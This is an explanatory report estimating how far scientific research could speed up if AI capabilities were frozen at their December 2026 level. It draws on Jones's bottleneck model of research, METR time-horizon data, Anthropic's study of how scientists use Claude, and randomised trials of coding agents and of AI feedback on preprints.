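# How much science today's AI could deliver if it stopped improving

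## What it would mean to freeze AI capabilities

A capability freeze is a scenario in which nobody builds an AI model more capable than today's best, while existing models stay in use. Scientists use two broad kinds of AI. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose systems at a given date, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. They can read papers, write code and analyse data. Specialised models do one scientific job, such as predicting the shape a protein folds into. The question is how much faster research would go if both kinds stayed as they are in December 2026 but kept spreading to more users and uses, a process called diffusion.

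The question matters mainly because of a dispute about pausing AI. A pause would leave existing models in use, so it would lose only the benefits that stronger models would have added. Opponents of a pause often overstate this loss by counting all the cures and cheap energy that AI might bring. Estimating the loss requires knowing what existing models can deliver on their own. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked for such an estimate over one year, five years and longer, and remarked on the lack of good analysis.

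### Three kinds of freeze

People use the word "pause" for policies that would treat science very differently. Three of them need separate names.

- Total freeze: no new models of any kind, general or specialised. Everybody keeps what exists on the day.
- Frontier freeze: no general-purpose model stronger than today's best, though researchers may go on training specialised models for proteins, crystals or the weather.
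- Narrow ban: no AI that improves AI. Models for medicine, physics or mathematics can go on advancing, and how far general models could advance with them would depend on where the law drew its line.

The total freeze is the main case below. It is the most restrictive of these policies for science, so whatever existing tools can deliver under it they can also deliver under a milder one. The frontier freeze is the variant, because specialised models account for much of AI's contribution to biology and materials science. The narrow ban is not really a freeze, and it matters more for policy than for the estimates, since its supporters hope it would move money and computing power from AI research into fields like biology.

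Fine-tuning is a borderline case. It means training a finished model further, usually on a narrower body of data. Guthmann's version of a pause would let a team keep fine-tuning a model each year with perhaps a hundredth of the computing power used to train it. A biologist who fine-tunes a general model on ten years of assay results has in effect made a new specialised model, which the frontier freeze allows but the total freeze does not.

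### What still moves under a total freeze

A total freeze would stop changes to a model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, but people could still find ways to get more out of them. Guthmann lists several things that could still improve: the harness (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop), the interfaces through which other programs call the model, the workflows that companies build around it, and the efficiency of data centres.

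Some of these improvements would lower the price per query. Engineers could store and reuse repeated computations, schedule the machines better and move to newer chips. They could no longer use the familiar method of training a small model to imitate a large one, because the small model would be new. Computing power for running models would probably jump early on, because the chips that laboratories now use to train their next systems would otherwise sit idle, and their owners would want to earn money from them. Cheap and plentiful queries help most where a machine can check the answer, since a user can then pay for a thousand attempts and keep the one that works.

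Better software and more skilful users could matter more than price. In the earlier days of code-writing models, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that increasing a model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million raised the share of its programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. On the same curve, a billion-dollar model would reach about 80%, and a trillion-dollar one only 90%. Record pass rates at the time were already higher than that, because users had found cleverer ways to apply existing models.

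It is unclear how far that history applies to science. Most scientific ideas don't come with tests the way programs do, so a user who tinkers with a harness for drug discovery gets much slower feedback. However, developers may currently neglect this kind of work, because a team that spends a year perfecting the software around one model may find that the next model makes the effort pointless. Chip designers turned seriously to multicore processors once they could no longer raise clock speeds as they had before, and a freeze might redirect AI engineers similarly.

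Laboratory robots could also keep improving mechanically and become more widely used, although the models that direct them would stay the same. These robots affect physical work, meaning research tasks done on matter or people, such as synthesis, animal studies and clinical trials. A language model can plan an experiment overnight, but a person or a robot still has to grow the cells.

For these reasons, research under a total freeze would speed up from its December 2026 pace for some time as users caught up with the tools.

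### AI in December 2026

Frontier models are usually measured by their time horizon, a metric devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest tests of public models, published in November 2026. The best of these models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish software tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). In mathematics, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, made with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of the prime numbers and had been open since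 1859. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). In the preceding six months, OpenAI had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture and the Navier-Stokes problem. The models are weaker at judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

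"A working week" on this measure is not equivalent to a week of a scientist's work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the measure was built on an earlier set of tasks. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time the humans took. The tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer. The human times are those of newcomers to a project, not people with years of experience on it. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set, which is one reason it has since added longer tasks. The estimates are also noisy. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6,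 with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Company data suggest that AI's horizons in real work are much shorter than benchmark scores imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios depend on the extrapolation, which Naam was criticising and METR did not measure, but METR's own caveats would lead one to expect a gap in this direction. Experimental science is probably among the areas where AI falls short of its benchmark results. Much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics came from training on problems with checkable answers. Newsroom America notes that this method is harder to apply where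 success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, and studies of ageing in mice take a long time to confirm.

"Today's best" AI is also hard to define, because laboratories have models that outsiders cannot use. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had made progress on a problem closely related to the Riemann hypothesis. The model raised the proven minimum share of the relevant zeros of the zeta function that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Alpöge's later proof took months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), and Alpöge is an Anthropic employee. Neither result is good evidence of what a scientist outside these laboratories can do with a subscription.

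A freeze could therefore stop at the best public model or at the best model in existence. The public model is the better choice here because diffusion can only spread what people can use. If laboratories later released their private models, scientists would get one further step, whose size can only be guessed. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a six-month private lead would make it about three times as long (2 to the power 6/3.6 is 3.2). Even that figure needs care, because equal multiples of the time horizon can differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for the models, while beyond that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though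 both are tenfold gains.

### Output, progress and outcomes

Claims that AI "speeds up science" conflate three quantities. Output is what researchers produce along the way, such as papers, candidate drugs and predicted crystal structures. Progress is improvement in a technical measure, such as the efficiency of a solar cell or the energy a battery stores per kilogram. Outcomes are the eventual effects on people, such as longer healthy lives or cheaper power.

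Scientific output can grow much faster than scientific progress or its benefits to people. Imagine that AI lets chemists propose ten times as many drug candidates, while hospitals can run only as many trials as before. Output has risen tenfold, but progress has risen only to the extent that the candidates entering trials are better, and nobody lives longer until regulators approve a drug and doctors have prescribed it for some years. In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that something like this happened to science well before the current models. Publications and researchers have multiplied while breakthroughs have not kept up, which they call the production-progress paradox. They worry that AI will widen the gap, because universities reward quantity and scientists have limited attention for new work. Breakthroughs are much harder to count than papers, so the size of the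 gap is open to dispute, but a rise in papers is not enough to conclude that progress or its benefits have risen too.

The Riemann proof shows a mild form of the problem in a field with no physical work. According to Torres, the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages when written out for human readers. Mathematicians know that the theorem is true, but Williams reports that they cannot yet tell whether the proof contains the new ideas they had hoped it would bring.

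Most of the estimates below measure progress using the research multiplier, the factor by which the rate of research progress rises for the same budget. A multiplier of 1.3 means that a field makes thirteen years of progress in ten, which need not produce 30% more papers or make lives 30% longer.

### Compared with what?

Frozen tools can be compared with two other scenarios. In the first, there is no AI, and researchers have computers and ordinary software but neither frontier models nor specialised ones. Frozen tools deliver a gain over this scenario, which is the part of AI's benefit that remains after a freeze. In the second, AI keeps advancing. The forgone benefit is what continued AI progress would have delivered over a period, minus what frozen tools deliver in the same period.

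In an invented example, a field without AI makes one year of progress per year, and frozen tools raise its pace to 1.3. With continued AI progress, the pace also starts at 1.3 but rises steadily by 0.2 a year. After one year, the frozen tools have added 0.3 years of progress, and the progress forgone because of the freeze is 0.1 years. After three years, both totals are 0.9. After ten years, the frozen tools have added 3 years of progress, and 10 have been forgone. Under these assumptions, the forgone progress grows with the square of the length of the freeze, because the models are the same on the first day and the gap in pace widens gradually. An estimate of the progress forgone per year of pause therefore means little without the length of the pause.

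Scientific progress without AI is fairly easy to estimate, since the record of research before these tools existed is a reasonable guide. Progress with AI that keeps improving is harder to estimate, and recent forecasts have done poorly. Williams notes that expert forecasters had put only a 10% chance on another of the Millennium problems, a famous set of prize problems in mathematics, being solved by the end of 2026. The pace of AI improvement may also be changing. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded in November that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the speed-up. Outsiders can do little to check this because Anthropic redacted most of the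 evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Doubling the pace of AI research also would not double the pace of medicine, where trials and animal studies would still take time.

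## How faster research tasks add up to faster research

Existing AI tools speed up some research tasks enormously and others barely at all, so estimating their effect on a whole field requires a rule for combining these uneven gains. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones proposes a model based on three facts about a field: the share of its tasks that machines perform, how good the machines are at those tasks, and how badly slow tasks hold back the rest.

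### Combining the tasks

The model starts with an outcome that people want to improve, such as the efficiency of solar cells or survival with a heart condition. Research on it consists of many tasks, each of which yields some amount of finished work, r. The rate of progress depends on an average of these amounts:

progress = A × (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

A covers everything outside the tasks, including whether the field gets harder as it advances. The bottleneck parameter, θ (theta), determines the type of average used.

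If one of two equally important tasks in a project becomes a million times more productive, the effect on overall progress depends on θ. When θ is 1, the formula is the ordinary average, and progress rises about 500,000-fold. When θ is 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and progress rises 1,000-fold. When θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, and progress can at most double because the other task is no faster. As θ approaches minus infinity, progress comes to depend only on the slowest task, and the benefit disappears. Jones assumes that θ is below zero.

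In the model, people can do every task, but machines can do only a fraction of them, called the automation share, γ (gamma). "Machines" includes centrifuges and telescopes as well as AI. A laboratory uses a machine for a task only if the machine does more work per dollar than a person would, so a capable but overly expensive tool doesn't raise γ. M is the average productivity of the machines at the tasks they do.

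The laboratory has a fixed budget, D, and divides it between machines and wages in whatever way gives the fastest progress. Solving for that division gives

progress = A × D ÷ [γ (μ/M)^b + (1 − γ)(w/H)^b]^(1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

Here μ is the price of machine time, w is the wage and H is people's productivity. μ/M is the cost of a unit of work done by a machine, and w/H is the cost of a unit done by a person. The bracket is a kind of average cost of research. If it falls, the same money buys more progress, and the research multiplier is the size of that increase. When θ is −1, b is one half, so the formula averages the square roots of the costs and then squares the result.

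### Better machines and wider automation

Suppose that machines become λ times as productive at the tasks they already do. If they start with a share s of research spending, then

research multiplier = [1 − (1 − λ^(−b)) × s]^(−1/b)

Wages make up around two thirds of research and development spending in American and OECD statistics, so Jones takes s to be one third. With θ at −1, infinitely productive machines then raise progress by a factor of (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25. Machines ten times as productive provide more than half of that gain, with a factor of 1.68, and machines a hundred times as productive give 2.04.

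Even 2.25 overstates AI's effect, since much of the non-wage third pays for buildings, materials and instruments that better software doesn't improve. If AI becomes infinitely good at half of the machine tasks and the other half don't change, the multiplier falls to (5/6)^(−2), or 1.44.

An increase of that size would still matter a great deal if it lasted. Jones calls gains of 1.2 or 1.5 times "economically meaningful AI" and illustrates them with productivity growth that rises from 1.8% to 2.6% a year. Over 150 years, growth at the higher rate would make people about fifty times as rich. The illustration assumes that the faster rate persists, but one-time gains in research tend to fade as a field gets harder.

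The other way to speed up research is to give machines more of the tasks. In this example, machines start with half of the tasks and a third of the spending, which implies that they are four times as cost-effective as people at what they do. If they take over a quarter of the remaining human tasks with the same advantage, progress becomes 1.19 times as fast. Taking over half of those tasks makes it 1.44 times as fast, and taking over all of them makes it 2.25 times as fast. From the same starting point, infinitely good machines would make progress four times as fast by taking over a quarter of the human tasks, and 225 times as fast by taking over nine tenths. Jones concludes that automating a wide range of tasks matters more than being brilliant at a few.

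This is fairly encouraging for what frozen tools could deliver. A freeze fixes most of what determines M, apart from cheaper queries and better software around the AI models. But scientists who now use AI only to polish their prose could also use it for statistics, literature searches and instrument code. In the model, this wider use raises the automation share, up to the limit of what the frozen tools can do.

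### How strong the bottlenecks are

The best statistical evidence on θ comes from a 2019 study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor. According to Jones, it estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, based on how results varied with who did the work. The estimates were below zero in every field, with a median of around −1.

That study varied people rather than machines. A weak co-author may hold back a paper much as a slow assay delays a drug, but the two could differ. Nobody has yet measured θ by experimentally varying what AI does in a project, and Jones suggests that designers of AI benchmarks should do this.

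Some of the other evidence is historical. Jones would need a lifetime to invert the matrix for a single large regression by hand, and a computer needs a minute, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not improved by anything close to that factor. Microscopes and telescopes outperform the human eye by similarly large margins. AlphaFold, a specialised model that predicts protein structures, made a hard step of biology quick without making drug design as a whole much faster. If θ were above zero, gains like these should have caused explosive progress.

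The historical cases are good evidence that θ is negative, but they give little evidence about whether it is −0.5, −1 or −2. Amdahl's law, the computer science rule for how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up, doesn't help much either. It has the same form as the model at θ = −1, combining the speeds of the parts as a harmonic mean. But the law follows from adding up running times, and whether research works the same way is an empirical question.

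Bottlenecks can also occur at more than one level. Progress on one disease has a limited effect on healthy lifespan if people then fall ill with another, so gains in each research programme don't translate directly into longer lives. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck" and expects it in the wider economy too, where sectors that improve slowly hold back overall growth.

### If only the physical work remained

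A simple example shows how much the overall speedup depends on θ and on what happens to the people whose work AI takes over. Suppose researchers in a field spend 40% of their time on physical work, and AI makes the other 60% instant and free. A laboratory in this field might have ten people, four at the bench and six at desks.

If everyone's effort stays where it was, the six desk workers have nothing useful to add, and the four at the bench run as many experiments as before. With θ at −1, progress is still 2.5 times as fast (1 divided by 0.4), because unlimited planning and analysis get more out of each experiment. If the six then retrain and join the bench, the laboratory runs 2.5 times as many experiments, each contributing 2.5 times as much as it originally did, so progress is 6.25 times as fast in total.

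The fixed-budget model assumes the second case, because the laboratory spends the wages it saves on whatever now limits its research. The same formula gives the gains for other values of θ.

| θ | Effort left where it was | Freed effort moved to physical work |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 6.25 times | 15.6 times |
| −1 | 2.5 times | 6.25 times |
| −2 | 1.6 times | 4.0 times |
| towards minus infinity | no gain | 2.5 times |

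The bottom row matches how people usually reason about time savings. If a ten-week project shrinks to four weeks, the scientist can start the next one sooner and finish two and a half times as many. In this calculation, the freed time has already gone into physical work, and better analysis adds nothing to the value of an experiment. Anyone who quotes 2.5 as the limit for such a field is therefore either assuming very strict bottlenecks or forgetting that staff can move to physical work.

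In practice, moving the staff would be slow. A statistician can't learn to run a mouse colony in a month, the animal rooms may be full, and extra experiments add the cost of reagents as well as wages. Some physical work also takes a fixed time however many people do it. Doubling the number of mice allows twice as many comparisons but doesn't make the mice age faster. The left-hand column is probably the better guide to the first years of a freeze, and the right-hand column to a field that has had time to reorganize around its laboratories.

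### Estimates for real fields

No field is close to the point where all of its desk work takes no time or effort. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude*, published on 5 November 2026 with Jones as one of its three lead authors, estimates how close existing models could bring fields to that point. It draws on 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026, all from personal subscriptions, and on a survey of 528 researchers.

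The estimates start from *SciNet* (Althoff, 2026), a public dataset of research tasks that Althoff and a colleague built with a language model and checked against published laboratory protocols. According to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (Park, 2026), a detailed summary on a Korean programmers' forum, the dataset divides science into 34 fields and 7,262 tasks and includes estimates of the hours researchers spend on each.

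The next step was to rate how well AI could do each task. A language model compared tasks two at a time and judged which suited AI better, and these comparisons produced a ranking, much as game results produce chess ratings. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account, reports that plotting data and running statistical tests ranked in the top fifth, while purifying mixtures and carrying out surveys in person ranked in the bottom fifth. Ratings were higher for tasks better suited to reinforcement learning (a correlation of 0.78), which trains a model by rewarding checkable successes, and lower for tasks with more hands-on work (−0.57).

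The study then converted the ratings into hours by counting the five steps of the survey's scale, from no AI involvement to full automation, as saving 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the human time on a task. Across tasks, current models could take over between 27% and 52% of the hours in a new study, depending on the field, with a median of 38%. In the study's cost model, an hour of an AI agent cost $30, an hour of a researcher cost $95, and saving one researcher-hour took a fifth of an agent-hour, so the laboratory paid $6 to save $95 of researcher time.

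With current capabilities and wide adoption, this gave multipliers of 2.02 in statistics, 1.96 in computer science and 1.41 in chemistry, for the same research budget. Art (1.35) and anthropology (1.36) were lower still, even though they involve little laboratory work. 新智元 explains that their work depends on interpretation, which developers can't easily turn into training problems with right answers.

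Two further scenarios assumed better AI. If AI did three quarters of all non-physical work, computer science would go nearly 8 times as fast, economics about 6 times, and laboratory and medical fields 2 to 3 times. If it did all of that work, statistics, computing, mathematics and several other fields would go 15 to 16 times as fast, and biology, chemistry and materials science 3 to 4 times.

These last figures fit Jones's formula well. A field with no physical work gets $95 of research for $6, or 15.8 times as much per dollar. For a field where 40% of the hours are physical, the formula with θ at −1 gives 3.3 times as much. If the slowest task alone set the pace, the figure would be 2.3. So even the modest figure for laboratory sciences assumes that speeding up other tasks partly makes up for the slow ones.

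Only the first scenario describes a freeze, since the other two require AI that can do things today's models can't. Cheaper computing would raise the multiplier only slightly. If AI does 30% of a field's work at a sixteenth of the human cost, halving the price of AI raises the multiplier from about 1.39 to 1.41, because the remaining human work already accounts for nearly all of the cost. Better software and more skilful users could increase the share of work that AI does, so chemistry's multiplier could exceed 1.41. The figures also compare research using AI with research using none, so they include some gains scientists have already made.

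### Biology, materials science and engineering

Chemistry is the best guide to biology and materials science because the three fields involve a similar mix of work. According to 新智元, physical tasks take up about 38% to 41% of research hours in biomedicine, chemistry, materials science and agriculture, but only around 4% in most other fields. Under the study's own cost assumptions, if AI's help is spread evenly over tasks, a field where AI takes on 27% of the research hours gets a multiplier of about 1.34, and a field at the median of 38% gets about 1.55. Biology and materials science very probably fall in this range, and since they resemble chemistry, 1.4 is a reasonable central figure for both. Engineering mixes simulation with building and testing, so its multiplier seems likely to fall between chemistry's 1.41 and computing's 1.96.

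These multipliers are too high as estimates of progress per dollar because, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) notes, the simulations don't fully account for spending on equipment and materials. If those costs make up a third of the budget, as in Jones's examples, AI does nothing to reduce them, and θ is −1, then chemistry's multiplier drops from 1.41 to about 1.25 and computing's from 1.96 to about 1.5. The multiplier for a laboratory science with all of its desk work automated drops from 3.3 to about 2. The drop would be larger in fields that need expensive instruments.

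Checking AI's work is another cost that could grow. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google and two partners, found substantial demand among scientists for verifying AI's output. If every hour of work taken over by AI needed twelve minutes of a researcher's attention, those minutes would cost $19, three times the cost of the AI, and the limit in purely computational fields would fall from 16 to under 4. Current multipliers would fall by less, or not at all if the survey's respondents had already allowed for checking when they judged how much AI could take over.

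The multipliers leave out any time AI saves outside research, because the model counts only research hours. Park reports SciNet's estimate that researchers spend 63.4% of their time on other work, such as teaching and reviewing. If AI cut that work by a tenth and scientists spent the saved time on research, they would have about 17% more research hours. Universities might instead have them teach more students.

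The weakest part of the estimate is the step from ratings to hours. Nobody timed scientists with and without AI on the 7,262 tasks. A language model judged which tasks suited AI, and the people surveyed were mostly active AI users in the life and health sciences, who may be more enthusiastic than their colleagues. Anthropic also sells the product being assessed. It presents the figures as scenarios that follow from assumptions, not as forecasts. Direct measurements of AI's effects have shown smaller gains. In a randomised trial of social scientists, Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) found 14% more empirical projects started after six months, but no more papers submitted or posted.

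If AI stopped improving, a sensible starting estimate for a laboratory science is that the gain, when it arrives, would multiply the rate of progress by 1.2 to 1.4. This assumes that nearly everyone who could use the tools does so.

### Where scientists use AI and what they value

The same study found that scientists use AI least for the activities they consider most important. They ranked coming up with ideas and hypotheses as most important to research results, followed by gathering data, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). The table compares each activity's share of research time with its share of sessions in Claude, the general assistant, and Claude Code, the programming agent.

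| Activity | Research time | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Data gathering is easy to explain, because much of it is physical. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's possible reasons for the low share of ideas included that scientists may prefer to think up their own hypotheses and that they may find current AI poor at it. Another was that a conversation about a dataset may produce a hypothesis but still count as data analysis.

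This last possibility deserves some weight. In a test on 5,000 artificial transcripts, the software that labelled the sessions identified the field correctly 83% of the time but the specific task only 69%, according to Park. The broad pattern held when the researchers kept only high-confidence labels, though these could still miss an idea that came up halfway through a session on something else. Sessions also vary in length, so a small share of sessions could account for a larger share of the thinking.

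Other data suggest that scientists do ask AI for ideas in some tools and at some stages of research. In Claude Science, a version of the assistant built for research, ideas and hypotheses made up 8% of sessions, slightly more than their share of research time. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied over half a million scientific messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academics. Reading and writing dominated there too, but scientists exploring a new direction often asked the model to propose what to investigate. Once they were working on a specific question, they typically supplied the idea themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it.

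### If AI's main contribution is better ideas

The task model handles ideas poorly because it treats coming up with them as one task among many, weighted by the effort it takes. If ideas take 7.1% of a field's effort and AI becomes infinitely good at producing them, Jones's formula with θ at −1 gives a multiplier of just 1.16. Most scientists would find that hard to believe, because they rank ideas first.

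The low figure depends on assuming that a task's output grows in proportion to the hours spent thinking. If that were so, and ideas mattered as much as scientists say, laboratories should already be spending far more of their time on them. It is more likely that good ideas are hard to get by spending more hours. A chemist who spends twice as long looking for a promising molecule may come up with the same molecule. If so, AI might supply something that research budgets could not previously buy, and its value would have little to do with the 7.1%.

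Suppose a laboratory can test twenty compounds a year, and one in twenty works. An AI that proposes two hundred more compounds with the same odds adds nothing, because the laboratory still can't test more than twenty. An AI that picks better compounds, so that one in ten works, doubles the laboratory's successes without speeding up any task. This gain would belong in A, the term in Jones's equation that the calculations hold fixed. Better selection can help most where most experiments fail. Perfect selection would raise this laboratory's successes twentyfold, but it could do little for a laboratory whose experiments nearly always work.

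Jones acknowledges this limitation, saying that the model handles creative search only in a simple way so that it can cover every kind of research. He also gives a reason to expect AI to be good at creative search. Each scientist knows a shrinking share of what humanity knows, so a system that has read everything could connect findings that no single person would have put together.

So far there is more evidence that AI increases the number of ideas than that it improves their quality. The scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, as one would expect if AI sped up generating hypotheses but not testing them. A backlog makes good selection more valuable, because scientists must decide which hypotheses to test first. Whether existing models choose better than experienced scientists is probably the largest uncertainty in the estimate, and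 we can't infer the answer from time savings.

AI may also change which questions scientists ask, and a freeze could matter here too. *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) models questions as points along a line, where neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers. In this model, AI can answer questions that are close enough to those science has already answered. For instance, it could predict the effect of a 30-milligram dose from results at 10 and 50 milligrams, but not the effect of a 100-milligram dose.

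Scientists in this model choose how far from existing knowledge to work. If AI can fill in only small gaps in knowledge, they ignore it. If it can fill in moderate gaps, they may choose less ambitious questions than they would have without it, because a discovery is worth more when AI can fill in everything between it and what was already known. They choose more ambitious questions only when AI can fill in large gaps. If AI stopped improving at the moderate stage, a field could therefore stay on safer questions for as long as the freeze lasted, whereas continued progress would eventually have moved the field past that stage.

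Gans doesn't regard the cautious stage as a loss, because people who rely on the research get more usable answers from it. In the model, Gans also assumes that AI can only fill gaps between known results. That was a common view of language models in early 2025, but it is harder to defend now that they have helped settle famous open problems in mathematics. If today's models can reach well beyond known results in some fields, a freeze would leave those fields at the adventurous stage, and the task-based multipliers would understate what frozen tools can do there. This is most likely in mathematics, since researchers in biology and materials science still have to test bold hypotheses by experiment.

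## What experiments and publication records show so far

The multipliers in the previous section rest on judgments about which tasks suit AI, so they need checking against what scientists with AI have produced. When Anthropic began surveying social scientists in early 2026, its researchers described the hope that "fast research execution should mean cheap and plentiful discovery". The best way to test this is an experiment in which access to AI is assigned at random. Otherwise, the scientists who choose AI may differ from those who don't, for instance by being more ambitious or having more money.

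### A randomised trial of coding agents

The closest test so far is the Anthropic trial mentioned above, which gave social scientists the coding agent Claude Code (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code*). Starting in March 2026, the team recruited 1,208 quantitative social scientists in the United States and Canada. It set aside 248 who already used coding agents and randomly chose 400 of the other 960 to receive two months of a paid plan that includes Claude Code, worth about $200. The remaining 560 got nothing. The team surveyed participants at the start, after three months and after six, and about four fifths of each group answered the last survey. It had registered the outcomes in advance, so it could not pick the most flattering ones afterwards.

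The winners used AI more than the control group did for routine work in the middle of a project. Anthropic found that 34% of winners used it to clean data, compared with 25% of the control group. For analysis the figures were 42% and 35%, and for robustness checks, which test whether a result survives different assumptions, they were 39% and 28%. The winners also started 14% more empirical projects. But they submitted or posted only 3.5% more papers, with a confidence interval from −6.4% to 14.5%, so the true effect could easily be zero. Claude Opus 5.5 graded the papers on six aspects of quality and scored the two groups about the same.

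Publication lag is an obvious explanation for the missing papers. A social scientist who starts a project in March will rarely have a paper to submit by September. Most of the papers counted must have been started before the trial, so the comparison mainly shows whether a coding agent helps people finish old projects. The free access also ran out after two months.

Another possibility is that coding was never the main bottleneck for these researchers. Faisal suggests that the bottlenecks may instead be choosing good questions, getting data and writing. The extra projects could also be weaker than usual, because a quick look at a dataset now takes so little effort that people start on ideas they would once have dismissed. A longer follow-up could help separate these explanations. If lag is the reason, the extra projects should lead to extra papers within a year or two. If the bottlenecks are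 elsewhere, many of the projects will stay unfinished.

The trial was also a weak test of large multipliers, because the two groups differed little in their use of AI. The gap was only 7 to 11 percentage points on each of the three tasks, and 14% of the control group bought the same plan themselves. In the model from the previous section, the median field gets a multiplier of about 1.55 when everyone uses AI wherever it helps. If the free plan moved a tenth of the winners from no use to full use, they would together produce only about 5% more than the control group. A trial of this size can't distinguish 5% from zero. Its result doesn't contradict the model, but it does make it unlikely that handing out coding agents raises a discipline's paper output by a fifth within six months.

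By the same reasoning, 14% more projects is a surprisingly large effect. If it came only from the tenth of researchers who used AI because of the offer, each would have had to more than double the number of projects they started. More likely, the agent also helped people who would otherwise have used a chatbot, since the usage figures count AI of any kind. Researchers also reported their own projects, and someone with a new tool to try may be quicker to call an idea a project.

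Software companies are a useful comparison because their work doesn't have to wait for journal publication. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, using records of about 300 million work events such as code changes and meetings. It compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents led firms to write 30% more lines of code and make 23% more of the larger submissions. The number of finished tasks, which the firms counted once the code was in use, did not rise significantly, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 12%.

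In this case, output stalled because of code review. Colleagues took longer to check each submission, wrote more comments and sent a larger share back for changes. Firms chose when to adopt AI, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. But it does show that output can stall for reasons other than lag, even in a field whose products are made entirely on computers. Research has a similar step, since co-authors and referees must check an analysis no matter who wrote the code.

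### An experiment with AI feedback on preprints

A second large experiment covered many more fields but tested a narrower use of AI, commenting on drafts. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied 31,020 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from 150 fields, all of which had appeared on arXiv in the first half of 2024. The team picked 15,542 at random and emailed their authors a private link to comments from a language model, including a review, alternative titles and a grammar check. The other authors received nothing.

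Over the next month, the papers with feedback had 12.55% more revisions than the rest. The absolute effect was small because authors seldom revise a preprint in any given month. There was one extra revision for every 200 papers, or about 80 in the whole treated group. Many authors presumably never opened the link, so the effect on those who read the comments was probably larger.

Some authors may have revised simply because an email reminded them of their draft. The experiment could not test this because it had no group that received an email without feedback. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reminder explains the result, partly because the feedback also seemed to change later behaviour. Among authors who had hardly used AI in their writing before, a detector attributed 15.0% of the text in later abstracts to AI for the treated group and 14.2% for the control group. The revisions also leaned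 slightly towards changes of substance over wording. Neither difference is big enough to settle whether the reminder explains the result.

Revisions rose by about 20% on papers whose authors all worked outside English-speaking countries, and by similar amounts among early-career and less-cited authors. The study detected no effect among authors in English-speaking countries or those with long careers. Many researchers can't ask a colleague next door to read a draft, as someone at a famous university can. If this pattern holds for other uses of AI, wider adoption during a freeze could help scientists with few colleagues and small budgets more than the average effect suggests.

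The experiment did not measure whether the revised papers were better science, and it used 2024 models, which are far weaker than today's. It shows that AI comments can lead some scientists to act on them, but it does not show that AI speeds up their field.

### Do scientists who use AI publish more?

Publication records cover far more scientists than any trial, but those scientists chose whether to use AI. In the best-known study of this kind, published in *Science* in 2025, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues associated AI use with 36% to 60% more preprints. They ran abstracts through a detector of AI-written text and dated each author's adoption of AI to the month of their first flagged abstract. They then compared the author's output before and after that month with the output of authors who had no flagged abstracts.

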